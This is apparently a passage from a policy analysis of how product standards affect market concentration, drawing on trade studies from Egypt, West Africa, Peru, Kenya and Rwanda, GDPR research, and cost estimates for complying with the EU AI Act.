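In *Do Product Standards Matter for Margins of Trade in Egypt?*, El-Enbaby, Hendy and Zaki (2014) found that sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) measures made Egyptian firms less likely to start exporting a new product to a new destination, but didn't significantly change how much they sold in markets they already served. A one-off fixed cost should have this effect, since firms that have already paid it have no reason to sell less. The evidence is narrow, though, because all the measures that affected products Egypt exports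 came from European countries, and 90% of them were about vegetables.

### Three countries where nobody left

Fiankor, Kassa and Lartey (2025), in *Trade Barriers or Catalysts?*, found the opposite on the question that matters most for concentration. They combined customs records from Burkina Faso, Malawi and Senegal, covering manufactured goods as well as food, with a count of the health rules and technical regulations that each destination applied to each product.

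Fiankor and colleagues found that more rules reduced firms' sales but had no effect on whether firms entered or left a market. A 1% increase in the number of rules was associated with a fall of about 0.07% in a firm's exports of a given product. When they estimated each sector separately, the falls were larger, at 0.13% for manufacturing and 0.17% for agriculture. At these rates, doubling the number of rules would lower a firm's sales by about 5% overall and 11% in agriculture. Farm exporters earned less because their prices fell, whereas manufacturers shipped smaller quantities.

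Small firms lost more than medium-sized and large ones. Manufacturers whose products were already high quality gained. The results did not depend on whether the destination was rich or poor, or inside or outside Africa.

Fiankor and colleagues infer that the rules mostly raised the cost of each unit, for instance by forcing firms to buy better inputs, and did little to raise fixed costs. If so, the mechanism in the selection model hardly operates for these firms. But the inference isn't very secure, because in the same kind of model a higher cost per unit also drives out barely profitable firms, as they note in their theory section. Raising either cost should cause some exits, so finding none may mean that their measure of rules is too imprecise to detect them.

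According to Fernandes and colleagues, Xiong and Beghin found no effect on African groundnut exports when the EU tightened its limit on aflatoxin, a poison that moulds produce, in 2002. They concluded that supply problems at home held exporters back, although Otsuki and colleagues had earlier linked stricter food safety limits to lower exports. AI developers also sometimes blame a rule for a failure with another cause, such as a shortage of computing power or money.

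### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement seems to come from how each study decides what counts as a rule.

| Study | Exporters | How it measures rules | Firms in the market | Sales of firms that stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontagné and colleagues | France | Health rules that drew an EU complaint | Fewer | Lower, mostly for small firms |
| Fontagné and Orefice | France | Technical rules that drew an EU complaint | Fewer, above all firms with many other markets | No change on average |
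| Fernandes and colleagues | 42 developing countries | Strictness of pesticide limits compared with home | Fewer, above all small firms | Lower |
| El-Enbaby and colleagues | Egypt | Health rules recorded at the WTO | Fewer new entrants | No significant change |
| Fiankor and colleagues | Burkina Faso, Malawi, Senegal | Number of health and technical rules | No change | Lower, mostly for small firms |

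Complaining to the WTO takes time and diplomatic effort, so governments save it for the rules that hurt most. Members notified the WTO of more than 13,000 new or changed technical rules between 1995 and 2009, but Fontagné and Orefice count only 318 complaints about such rules between 1995 and 2011. A study based on complaints therefore covers roughly the harshest 2% of rules.

A count of rules gives a ban and a labelling requirement the same weight. It also includes rules that help exporters by reassuring buyers that a product is safe. If some rules drive firms out and others draw them in, the average effect can be close to zero even when the separate effects are not. Among Peru's food exporters, for example, only the most restrictive measures significantly reduced the chance of exporting or made firms more likely to leave.

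*The effects of non-tariff measures on agri-food trade* (2018), a review of food-trade research, finds that estimates of how health and technical rules affect trade vary widely from paper to paper. The standard deviation is about 3.5 for technical barriers and 3.7 for health rules, but 2.2 for pesticide limits alone. Researchers agree more closely when they all study one well-defined rule whose strictness they can measure.

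Counting rules can't be the whole explanation, because some studies that count them do find fewer sellers. According to Fontagné and Orefice, Bao and Qiu counted the technical rules that countries reported to the WTO between 1995 and 2008 and found that more rules reduced trade at the extensive margin and increased it at the intensive margin. The kind of exporter may matter too. A firm in Malawi that already sells abroad has overcome poor transport and expensive credit, so one more rule may make little difference to whether it keeps exporting.

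Using the French figures to predict the effect of an AI law assumes that the law is harsh enough for a foreign government to protest. That might be true of a rule requiring approval before release, but it is much less plausible for the technical file and copyright policy that the AI Act requires for a smaller general-purpose model. Harsh rules are also sometimes relaxed. About half of the EU's complaints about health rules ended in a full or partial solution, usually by informal agreement, and complaints in general took about three years to settle.

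### Firms inside the regulating country

Exporters can leave a market and survive on their sales elsewhere, but local producers usually can't. The best evidence on local firms comes from Macedoni and Weinberger, who found that large Chilean manufacturers gained on small ones in both sales and survival as the number of SPS rules in their industry grew. They compared firms within the same industry and year, so a recession or a boom in copper prices doesn't explain the difference.

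The model also estimates how strongly regulation of all kinds affected which firms survived in each industry. On average, regulation in 2000 lowered a firm's chance of surviving by 40%. Chemicals, motor vehicles, food, and books and journals were the most heavily regulated industries, and furniture and clothing the least. In 2005, rules appeared stricter than was justified under the model in five of 38 industries, fewer than in 2000.

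The 40% figure is far larger than anything in the French data, and it deserves less trust. Macedoni and Weinberger did not observe firms closing. They inferred the figure from the distribution of sales in each industry, based on how many small firms seem to be missing compared with their model's prediction. They acknowledge that many other policies could produce the same gap. The rise in large firms' relative sales is the more useful result because it rests on observed data. It also comes from a study that counts harsh and mild rules alike, so a mixture of the two can still shift sales towards large firms.

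### Europe's data protection law

None of this evidence concerns software. The closest digital case is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. Like the AI Act, it applies to companies outside Europe that serve people there. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and must be able to show that it complies. Fines can reach 4% of global turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

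*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracks the web technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used. These are outside companies that supply services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of vendors for visitors from the EU fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%. That is a substantial change for a single week, since the HHI in the five-firm market described earlier rises by 21% when two firms leave.

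The increase in market concentration came mainly from vendors that handle personal data, and vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained share. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found no sign that websites asking visitors for consent caused it.

Customers dropped the small vendors in this study, though the vendors hadn't necessarily failed to comply and many may have been able to afford compliance. A website is responsible for choosing vendors that handle its visitors' data lawfully, so it has a reason to prefer a well-known company with a large legal department. In the selection model, each firm leaves because of its own costs, so the model omits this route to concentration. Losing customers this way could also affect AI start-ups that sell to banks or hospitals, even if a law exempts the start-ups.

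By the end of 2018, both the fall in the use of vendors and the rise in concentration had disappeared for the market as a whole, but they persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators scrutinised most. Website owners may have panicked in May, seen few fines and gone back to their old suppliers. If so, the rebound reflects weak enforcement, and a strictly enforced law would have a more lasting effect. Alternatively, small vendors may have needed a few months to get their paperwork in order, in which case the damage was temporary. The persistence in advertising fits the enforcement explanation better, though advertising also depends more heavily on personal data than most other web services do.

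A separate study by Christian Peukert and colleagues, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), supports the finding on Google. After the law took effect, websites, including many that the law didn't bind, reduced their connections to outside technology providers. Google lost less than other providers and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

### How much of the concentration the law caused

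Google's gain may be partly due to its own decisions. In April 2018 the company said it would stop giving European advertisers the user identifiers that let them compare its advertising results with those of rival services, citing the new law. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority warned in its 2020 report on online platforms and digital advertising that large platforms have an incentive to interpret data protection rules in ways that entrench their advantage. On this view, a dominant company used the law as an excuse for conduct that competition authorities could have stopped, and the remedy is stronger competition policy rather than a weaker privacy law.

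The objection is good but incomplete. Without the law, Google would have found the restriction harder to justify to its customers and to regulators. The objection also doesn't explain why websites dropped small vendors in areas where Google had changed nothing. But it is right that the 17% increase can't all be attributed to compliance. In AI, the nearest equivalent would be a cloud provider or app store that refused small developers and cited a safety law as its reason.

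*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, examines 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused about a third of available apps to exit, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. In the paper's model of the app market, app use and the benefit that consumers get from apps are both about a third lower in the long run with the law than without it.

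These effects are much larger than any the trade studies found, and the fall in entry is more serious than the exits. Many of the apps that left may have had hardly anyone using or maintaining them. But developers and investors can't tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so halving the number of launches removes some future successes along with the failures. Newcomers in the selection model also don't know how good they are until they have paid to enter, but having fewer entrants does less harm there because the weakest would have left anyway.

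It is hard to find a comparison group because almost any app in the store can reach users in Europe, so the law left no large set of similar apps unaffected. Google also tightened its own requirements during these years. It pressed developers to publish privacy policies, and from August 2018 it required new apps to support recent versions of Android. An abandoned app could have lost its place in the store because of either the law or Google's requirements. The timing suggests that the law was an important cause, but a third is probably an upper estimate of its effect on exits. Unlike the rise in vendor concentration, the fall in app entry did not clearly reverse during the period that Janssen and colleagues studied.

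Mert Demirer, Diego Jiménez Hernández, Dean Li and Sida Peng had a better comparison group. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), they used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. After the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data than the American ones and did 15% less computing. Demirer and colleagues estimate that companies behaved as if the law had raised the cost of data by 20% on average.

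That figure measures a cost that grows with the amount of data a company keeps, so it is closer to the 6% levy in the five-firm example, where nobody left, than to a fixed cost. The method also can't detect most fixed costs. A lawyer's fee for writing privacy documentation is the same however much data a company stores, so it doesn't affect how much the company stores. The 20% therefore estimates the cost of the law's restrictions on using data, and it leaves out much of the paperwork that critics expect to concentrate the market.

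## When standards lead producers to improve

Some firms that stay in a market make a better product because a rule requires it, and a count of the firms that leave doesn't capture this improvement. This upgrading is the usual answer to the claim that compliance rules concentrate the market. If a standard improves the firms that meet it, losing a few sellers may be worth accepting. A small firm that upgrades may also keep customers it would otherwise have lost.

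### Why a rule can raise quality

Careful producers often earn no more than careless ones because buyers can't tell them apart. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025*, which is about standards, describes how a whole economy can get stuck this way in what it calls a low-quality trap. Customers with little money choose on price, so firms can't recover the cost of improving. Credit and testing services are scarce too, so few firms take the risk.

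One solution is a certificate that buyers trust. In the Bank's company surveys, firms with an international certificate sell more than similar firms without one, and the gap is widest in poorer countries, where buyers have fewer other reasons to trust a seller. But better firms are also more likely to seek certificates, so some of the gap would exist without certification.

A standard also gives firms a definite target. A grower who knows the exact residue limit can choose pesticides, train staff and show a lender what the money is for. In a 1991 model by the economist Uri Ronnen, a standard leads even a firm that already meets it to improve. Two firms sell products of different quality, partly to avoid competing on price. A legal minimum forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which makes the products more alike and price competition tougher. The higher-quality firm then improves its own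 product to set it apart again. This depends on the lower-quality firm staying in the market, because without a rival the higher-quality firm has no reason to do this.

Large buyers can also pay for improvements, or at least reward them. Nespresso's coffee supplier programme in Colombia requires high yields and quality. According to *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, part of the Bank's report, growers in the programme invest an extra $297 per hectare and spend 11 cents more on each kilogram. They gross about $2.60 per kilogram, 10% more than other growers. If the whole gain came from price, it would be worth about 24 cents per kilogram, or 13 cents after the extra running costs. A grower would then have to sell roughly 2,350 kilograms from each hectare to recover the investment. That probably takes more than one harvest, so the programme pays only for growers who expect the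 buyer to come back.

### Peru's food exporters

Few studies measure quality directly, because it is hard to observe. In *Standards, Trade Margins and Product Quality*, Curzi, Schuster and colleagues inferred it from sales, using customs records for 7,263 Peruvian food exporters from 2000 to 2014. If two firms sell asparagus in the United States at $2 per kilogram and one sells more, that firm's asparagus counts as better under their method. They then looked at what changed in markets with a health rule harsh enough to draw a complaint at the World Trade Organization. Peru had raised only three of these complaints, so its exporters' troubles are unlikely to explain the results.

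The harsh rules drove out small exporters, as they did in France, and roughly halved the sales of the firms that stayed. The paper reports a 65% fall, but its logarithmic estimates correspond to 45% to 51%. The remaining firms charged more, and better quality accounted for most of the price increase. Among them, small firms improved quality more than large ones, probably because large exporters' products were already closer to what the rules required.

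Ordinary health rules and technical regulations had nearly the opposite effect. Where they applied, Peruvian firms were more likely to export and sold more. Prices rose too, but quality didn't. Curzi and colleagues suspect that these rules increase the market power of the firms that remain in the market.

These findings complicate the arguments on both sides of the AI debate, because the same rules that improved products also drove small exporters away. If AI laws work the same way, a demanding test before release would improve more models and drive out more competitors than a duty to publish a safety framework, which would do little of either.

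The results also differed by product. Fruit and vegetables vary widely in quality, and their quality rose by more than their price, so buyers got better value. Meat and dairy products vary less, and about half of their price increase was unrelated to quality.

Curzi and colleagues infer quality from how much a firm sells at a given price, so some of the apparent improvement may come from firms picking up the customers of departed rivals. In a Chilean study that the World Bank cites, stricter technical regulations raised quality mainly by shifting market share to better firms, without improving every firm. Sales are also a poor guide to safety. Customers may well prefer an AI model that refuses fewer requests, and this method would count it as the better product.

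### Senegal's bean growers

Senegal's fruit and vegetable exports grew from 2,700 tons in 1991 to 16,000 tons in 2005. Nearly all of them went to the European Union, even as it tightened its rules on pesticide residues, hygiene and traceability and European supermarkets added private standards. To find out what happened to Senegal's small growers, Maertens and Swinnen (2007), in *Trade, Standards and Poverty*, surveyed 300 farm households and interviewed nine of the 20 exporting companies around Dakar.

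At first the exporters helped small growers upgrade. They supplied seeds, chemicals and technical advice on contract, and sometimes cash credit. Some inspected the fields every day or every week, or took over the spraying. The larger exporters sometimes received advance payment from their European buyers, so part of the money for upgrading came from the market that had set the standard.

Then the large exporters began to grow more of the beans themselves because they thought this would better guarantee quality. Their association agreed that members should aim to grow at least half of their beans on their own estates. Between 2000 and 2005, the share of local households that grew beans on contract fell from 23% to 10%, and the share with someone working on an estate rose from under 10% to 34%. Of the contract farmers, 72% lost their contracts, and 43% of those went to work on the estates.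 The number of bean exporters fell from 27 to 20 in three years, while the three largest raised their combined share from less than half to two-thirds.

Poor households still gained. Maertens and Swinnen estimate that poverty in the area was 14 percentage points lower than it would have been without the export trade. They compared households with similar land, education and family size, and found that estate work raised a household's yearly income by about 1.9 million CFA francs and contract farming by about 4 million. Contracts went mostly to households with more land, while estate jobs were open to those with little, so the shift to estates spread the gains more widely. However, a farmer who exchanged a contract for a job lost about half of the benefit. Colen, Maertens and Swinnen (2012), in *Private Standards, Trade and Poverty*, later found that certification raised farm workers' daily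 wages and lengthened their contracts, but didn't make the contracts more secure.

The income estimates come from one survey. Households that joined the export trade may have differed from the others in ways it didn't record, such as ambition or contacts. The changes in market share are easier to trust because they come from the companies' own figures.

Senegal's experience supports the claim that standards concentrate the market, but weakens the conclusion that critics usually draw from it. Large exporters took over, but poor people benefited because the exporters' estates hired about 12,000 workers. Jobs would make up for less in AI. The engineers of a failed start-up could probably find work at a large laboratory, but that wouldn't address the main reason to want many AI developers, which is to avoid leaving a few companies in control of the technology.

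### Farmers who gave up certification

In Kenya, many smallholders tried to meet GlobalGAP and then stopped. GlobalGAP is a private standard for safe farming that many European supermarkets expect their suppliers to follow. In *Small-scale farmers who withdraw from GlobalGAP*, Graffham, Cooper and colleagues (2007) interviewed 102 growers who had left the scheme or never finished joining it. Their farms averaged about three acres. Only 45% had ever been certified, and all of those had left within three years.

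The growers said they dropped the scheme mainly because of the cost of investing and keeping up with it, and because the price for certified crops was no higher, or not high enough. Many still thought the scheme had helped them, with 70% mentioning better hygiene and 55% mentioning safer use of chemicals.

Of the growers interviewed, 83% still exported after leaving the scheme, although they sold less, at lower prices and with less help from buyers. They could keep exporting because some buyers didn't insist on a certificate. If an AI law set the requirement, no buyer could waive it, so developers who dropped out would be shut out of the market more often.

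Graffham and colleagues interviewed only people who had dropped out, so their survey can't show how common this was. Their earlier work in Kenya suggested that 60% of the small growers who supplied European supermarkets before GlobalGAP had lost that market. Some large exporters said the cost of running a compliant supply chain had led them to buy from fewer, larger farms.

Helping farmers get certified doesn't ensure that they earn more. In a project that ran from 2004 to 2007 in Kenya, Ghana, Thailand and Macedonia, 17 of 23 supported groups of farmers obtained certificates, according to GLOBALG.A.P.'s *Capacity building projects*. But *Is GlobalGAP certification sustainable?* (Holzapfel and Wollni, 2014) found that in Thailand the benefit depended on who ran the group. Farmers in groups they managed themselves earned significantly more, while farmers in groups managed by exporters, and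 smaller farmers generally, didn't see comparable gains. An exporter that runs the group can probably keep more of the extra revenue.

### Barriers and catalysts

By 2004, there were two main views of food standards, and Jaffee and Henson tried to rebalance the debate in *Standards and agro-food exports from developing countries*. The first view treats standards as barriers, because poor countries lose markets when they lack the laboratories and administrators to prove compliance, or when rich countries use the rules to protect their own farmers. The second treats them as catalysts, because a strict rule pushes producers to modernise and helps those who do so stand out.

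Each case above fits both views. Strict European rules didn't stop Senegal's exports from growing sixfold, but most of its contract farmers lost their contracts. In Peru, rules that raised quality among the small firms that survived drove other small firms out. Kenyan farmers improved their hygiene but then couldn't afford to continue. Whether a standard acts as a barrier or a catalyst therefore depends on which producers one follows, and for how long. Standards will tend to look like catalysts in studies that stop at certification, and like barriers in surveys of former members, such as the Kenyan one.

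The same problem affects the World Bank's summary of 28 studies of firms that adopted standards. All 12 estimates for sales growth were positive, as were 13 of 16 for profits and seven of nine for productivity. Most of these firms chose to adopt a standard, presumably because they expected to benefit, so the results are a weak guide to what happens when a law requires everyone to comply.

### The World Bank's warning and Rwanda's ladder

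Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson found about two decades ago that compliance cost firms in poorer countries an average of $425,000. The World Bank gives this figure as the maximum, but because it is an average, some firms must have paid more.

Certificates themselves cost far less. For the environmental management standard ISO 14001, a small German company pays about $3,000, and an Ethiopian one between $700 and $5,000. Most of the cost of compliance comes from new equipment, consultants and training, or from sending samples abroad when no local laboratory can test them. Ethiopia has fewer than 100 auditors for ISO standards, compared with more than 12,000 in Germany. Overlapping standards raise the cost further. One textile manufacturer in Pakistan reported spending about $75,000 a year on 15 sustainability standards and labels that its buyers required, or about $5,000 each, although many of them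 had similar requirements.

In the foreword to the World Bank's report, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, warns that standards a country lacks the capacity to meet lead to uneven enforcement, corruption and market concentration. Nigeria's strict cement standards, for example, limited competition and benefited the dominant producer, Dangote. Gill recommends tiered standards, so that small firms can start at a basic level and move up instead of facing "a cliff that only dominant incumbents can scale" (World Bank).

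The Bank's model for this approach is a Rwandan programme called Zamukana Ubuziranenge, or "striving for quality". According to the Rwanda Standards Board's *About Zamukana Ubuziranenge (ZU) Program*, advisers first compare a small firm's practices with the relevant standard and train its staff. They then work alongside the firm as it moves up each level, and assess whether it is ready to apply for a certificate. Testing and certification have been free for most small firms since January 2025. The programme had reached about 988 firms and cooperatives by June 2025, though that total includes 33 cooperatives that received training in managing grants.

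The evidence on Rwandan certificates is promising but not yet strong. *Striving of for quality* (Bai, Bassi and colleagues, 2026) links certification records to tax data and compares certified firms with similar firms that had never been certified. Two years after their first certificate, firms had about 35% more revenue and 30% more staff, but there was no clear rise in revenue per worker. They sold around 50% more to each business customer in Rwanda without gaining more of these customers, which suggests that existing buyers trusted them with larger orders.

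Firms whose products had passed a test seemed to gain, while firms that had certified only their management systems showed no significant improvement. This could matter for AI because a published safety framework, like a management certificate, covers a company's procedures. The evaluations that Europe requires of the largest models are closer to product tests. However, the Rwandan sample is small once divided by type of certificate, and management certificates may take longer to produce gains.

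Bai and colleagues call their results suggestive, since a firm may seek a certificate because it is about to grow. They plan a randomised trial of the Rwandan programme, with laboratory tests to show whether firms make better products or only become better at proving the quality of what they already make.

### What separates upgrading from exclusion

Firms in these cases tended to upgrade when they had time to prepare, when someone rewarded the result, and when others shared the cost. The studies don't cover AI developers, so they can show which conditions to look for in AI but not whether those conditions would have the same effect.

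Advance notice lets a firm fit compliance work into its normal investment cycle. In 2022, the EU passed a law requiring USB-C charging sockets on phones by 2024 and laptops by 2026, and even Apple changed its design. But notice isn't enough by itself. The EU adopted its data protection law two years before it took effect, and websites still dropped many of their small vendors in the first week.

A small AI company also needs to know what the rules will require. The last part of the Bank's report, *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket*, explains that the AI Act requires a risk management system for high-risk uses but leaves the details to voluntary European standards. A company that follows those standards is presumed to comply. Postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027 therefore helps a start-up much more if the standards are final well before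 then. Frontier developers, however, replace their models so often that a test written two years in advance may be out of date when it applies.

A price premium or extra sales must cover the continuing cost. Kenyan growers left because they lacked such a return, while Rwandan firms seem to have gained one through larger orders. In AI, the premium could come from business customers, as it does in Tsoy's model, if they ask for safety evidence. Banks and hospitals are the most likely to ask because they have their own regulators. But they could also decide that a well-known supplier is safest, as many websites did under the data protection law. Researchers could test whether small developers with an independent evaluation win more contracts than similar developers without one.

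Catastrophic risks fall mostly on people who aren't customers, so the market looks rather like the low-quality trap, and a legal requirement may be producers' only reason to improve.

Testing is affordable only if there are enough testers. Independent evaluators are the AI counterpart of Ethiopia's scarce auditors. The European Code of Practice excuses companies that can't find qualified evaluators, so its drafters evidently expected a shortage. The exception spares small developers a duty they can't meet, but it leaves them without evidence to show customers. Published templates, such as the simplified ones Europe offers smaller companies, reduce paperwork but don't make testing cheaper.

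AI start-ups will probably find it harder than small farmers to get financing from their buyers. Exporters in Senegal financed small growers because they needed beans from many fields. A bank that wants a chatbot needs only one or two suppliers and can go to the market leader. A cloud company or a large laboratory might pay for a start-up's testing if it wanted to resell the start-up's product. But the Senegalese exporters later replaced many of their small growers with their own estates, and a large AI company could likewise buy the start-up or copy its product.

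AI law already has stepwise levels in one sense, because developers below certain computing and revenue thresholds have fewer duties. In the Rwandan programme, a firm moves up when it is ready, with an adviser's help. In Europe, an AI developer takes on all of the heavier duties at once when a training run passes 10^25 FLOP, which for a young company is closer to Gill's cliff than to a gradual progression.

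Regulatory sandboxes, which the AI Act also provides for, are closer to the Rwandan approach. They let a developer test a system under a regulator's supervision before selling it, and learn what the rules require while mistakes are still easy to fix. If more companies apply than a sandbox can take, regulators could award the places by lottery and later compare the companies that got in with those that didn't, much as Bai and colleagues plan to do in Rwanda.

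## What AI safety documentation costs and who bears it

A place in a regulatory sandbox matters most to a company that would otherwise struggle to pay for compliance. The number of AI companies in that position depends on how large their compliance costs are relative to their other fixed costs, because in the selection model that ratio determines how many firms leave.

AI safety laws apply to both the few laboratories that train frontier models and the many smaller firms that build products on models others trained. These two groups have very different budgets. Europe's postponed high-risk duties cover some of the smaller firms' products, such as software that ranks job applicants.

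### Makers of frontier models

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest text then under negotiation, the European Parliament's draft Article 28b. The final Act replaced that article, so the figures do not show what compliance costs today. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, was arguing for stricter rules when it published them.

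For in-house evaluation, it assumed five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in training compute. For outside evaluation, it assumed experts at $3,000 a day plus a flat fee of €30,000. It also assumed that a model had a 10% chance of failing and needing a second test at 10^24 FLOP, and a 90% chance at 10^26. Finally, it added a flat €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to control its own work.

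| | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| In-house evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| Outside evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total compliance cost** | **€0.82 million** | **€1.41 million** |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

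From the smaller model to the larger one, the compliance cost rises by a factor of 1.7 while the investment rises by a factor of 33. Compliance therefore takes up a share of investment nearly twenty times larger for the smaller model, which fits the claim that compliance rules concentrate development. But the cost would also have to be large enough to change what firms do, and The Future Society concluded that it was negligible.

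The 0.07% looks so small partly because the investment figure includes the purchase of the whole chip cluster. For GPT-4, that meant about 25,000 chips at $12,500 each, plus the equipment to connect them. At 10^26 FLOP, hardware makes up 97% of the total, yet a laboratory reuses its chips for the next model. The Future Society defended counting the full purchase on the grounds that raising the capital is the real obstacle, and that cloud companies often had no cluster large enough to rent out. That makes sense for judging who can enter the market, but it overstates what one model costs.

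*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), published by the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run much lower, at roughly $100 million in 2023. The same compliance bill would be about 1.5% of that, some twenty times The Future Society's percentage. That is still small, and even if the bill were five times higher, it would be less than a tenth of the cost of the training run.

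At 10^24 FLOP the hardware matters less, because salaries make up about two-thirds of the €61 million. The Future Society assumed a staff bill of €41 million for every size of model, half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. A start-up would spend far less. If it paid its staff €5 million and rented computing for €2 million, the same compliance bill would take up 12% of its budget. The start-up could reduce that share by hiring in Europe, where salaries are a half to a third of those in San Francisco, but it would still be far above 1.34%.

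The estimate leaves out several costs of the current rules, including protecting model weights against theft and reporting incidents. It also leaves out delay, which could be the largest cost. Holding back a model that would earn €100 million a year costs its developer about €8 million in sales each month, nearly six times the total estimated compliance cost at 10^26 FLOP. The developer avoids this loss, though, if evaluators can do their work while it finishes the product.

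In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP report to it every quarter, but the rule never took effect. The department expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025). That would cost each company about $33,500 a year if lawyers did all of it at the $100.61 an hour that California's economists use. Trade associations called the department's estimate far too low. Peko Wan, who runs the payments company Pundi X, put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year for each company. The top of that range is less than 1% of the cost of a $100 million training run.

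Laboratories would also do much of this work without a law. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management was still voluntary. A law that requires a framework therefore adds little to these companies' costs, but a newcomer has to write its first one, which gives the established laboratories a head start. California reduces that advantage a little by making large developers publish their frameworks, so newcomers can see how others wrote theirs.

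Costs that are low today may rise. O'Keefe and Frazier cite nuclear power, where quality assurance rules raise the cost of concrete by an estimated 23% and of steel by 41%. If California adopted the governor's November 2026 proposals for independent testing at every stage of training, the cost would recur throughout development, and The Future Society's figures would be a poor estimate of it.

### Small firms building high-risk applications

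Almost every estimate of the cost to small firms traces back to the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. The Brussels think tank CEPS carried it out with two consultancies in late 2020, before generative AI became a mass product. It priced compliance with five sets of requirements for a single AI system that costs €170,000 to develop.

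The study estimated that staff would need 343 hours for the paperwork and checks, which comes to about €11,000 at €32 an hour. It added €12,800 a year for a fifth of a full-time employee's time and €5,500 for data and security testing. The total is €29,277, or 17% of the cost of the system. Subtracting work that firms already do reduces it to €18,629, or 11%.

The Commission then arrived at a much lower figure from the same numbers. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost to the economy at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025. The full assessment shows that the Commission moved the €7,764 for human oversight to the companies that use the system. The Commission dropped the €10,733 for robustness and accuracy because a competent firm would test its product anyway. That left about €10,800, and it then deducted roughly a third for other things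 firms already do. This gave €6,000 to €7,000 per system, about 4% of the system's cost, plus €3,000 to €7,500 where an outside body has to check it.

Those deductions are reasonable for a careful firm, but a careless firm would have to pay for all of the work. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, told Tech Monitor that if companies already do these things, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". The Commission replied that fundamental rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies and other actors". These points can both be true. A law of this kind costs the most for firms that had been doing the least, as intended, but the Commission's average doesn't show what those firms would pay.

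Most of the experts who reviewed the figures at a workshop thought the estimate's hourly rate of €32 was too low for AI staff. Doubling the rate raises the total from €29,277 to about €53,000. They also expected testing to cost more than the study assumed, at least in the early years, because there were no common procedures for testing AI.

### The dispute over quality management systems

These amounts are small next to the cost of a quality management system, which the Act requires of every provider of a high-risk system. Setting one up from scratch costs between €193,000 and €330,000, and running it costs another €71,400 a year, according to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021). The Commission did not count this cost. Its staff said that most companies making AI systems already have a quality management system and that counting it would be "misleading", according to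 ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

That assumption is fair for a maker of lifts or medical scanners, but much less safe for a ten-person company that sells hiring software. The Commission's support study found that, under Europe's medical device rules, many software-only companies had to certify a quality management system for the first time. It warned that the upfront cost might be too high for small firms and "could effectively impose an entry barrier to the market".

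This disagreement matters more for concentration than any other in the debate. A cost that recurs with each new system gives a large firm little advantage, as the Commission argued, because the large firm also has to pay it again each time. A company sets up a quality management system only once, and adding another product to it is cheap. Take the lower CEPS figure. A firm with one system would pay €193,000 plus €29,277, about €222,000. A firm with 20 systems would pay about €39,000 for each. (A larger company's system would cost more to set up, so the real gap is narrower.)

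In the press release *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller wrote that a typical small or medium-sized company with a high-risk AI system would face costs of up to €400,000, a figure that includes a quality management system. CEPS thinks he added the top of its range for setting up a quality management system to the cost of running it for a year. The sum is right as a worst case, but it applies only to a firm that has no such system, and much of it falls in the first year.

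Mueller's figure for the whole economy is much harder to defend. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, claimed that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. The support study's higher forecasts of European AI investment from 2021 to 2025 add up to €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. Reaching the total this way means counting every AI system in Europe as high-risk and assuming that no firm was already doing any of the work. CEPS objected to both assumptions. If a tenth of systems are high-risk, as the study assumed, and firms get credit for existing practice, the cost is about €2.4 billion on the same forecasts.

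Mueller also estimated that 35% of the economy by value fell into high-risk sectors. CEPS replied that the Act covers particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide admissions. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, add that the Center conflated the Commission's assessment with the support study, which treat some cost categories differently.

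The confusion persisted in March 2026, when The Parliament Magazine published *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE whose headline still used the old total. The article put the initial cost for a 50-person company at €320,000 to €600,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. After the 2026 amendment to the Act, ACT | The App Association (2026) wrote that "Commission impact assessments" had put the cost of one high-risk product in the hundreds of thousands of euros. The Commission's own estimate was about €10,000. The larger figure comes from the support study and applies only to firms that start without a quality management system.

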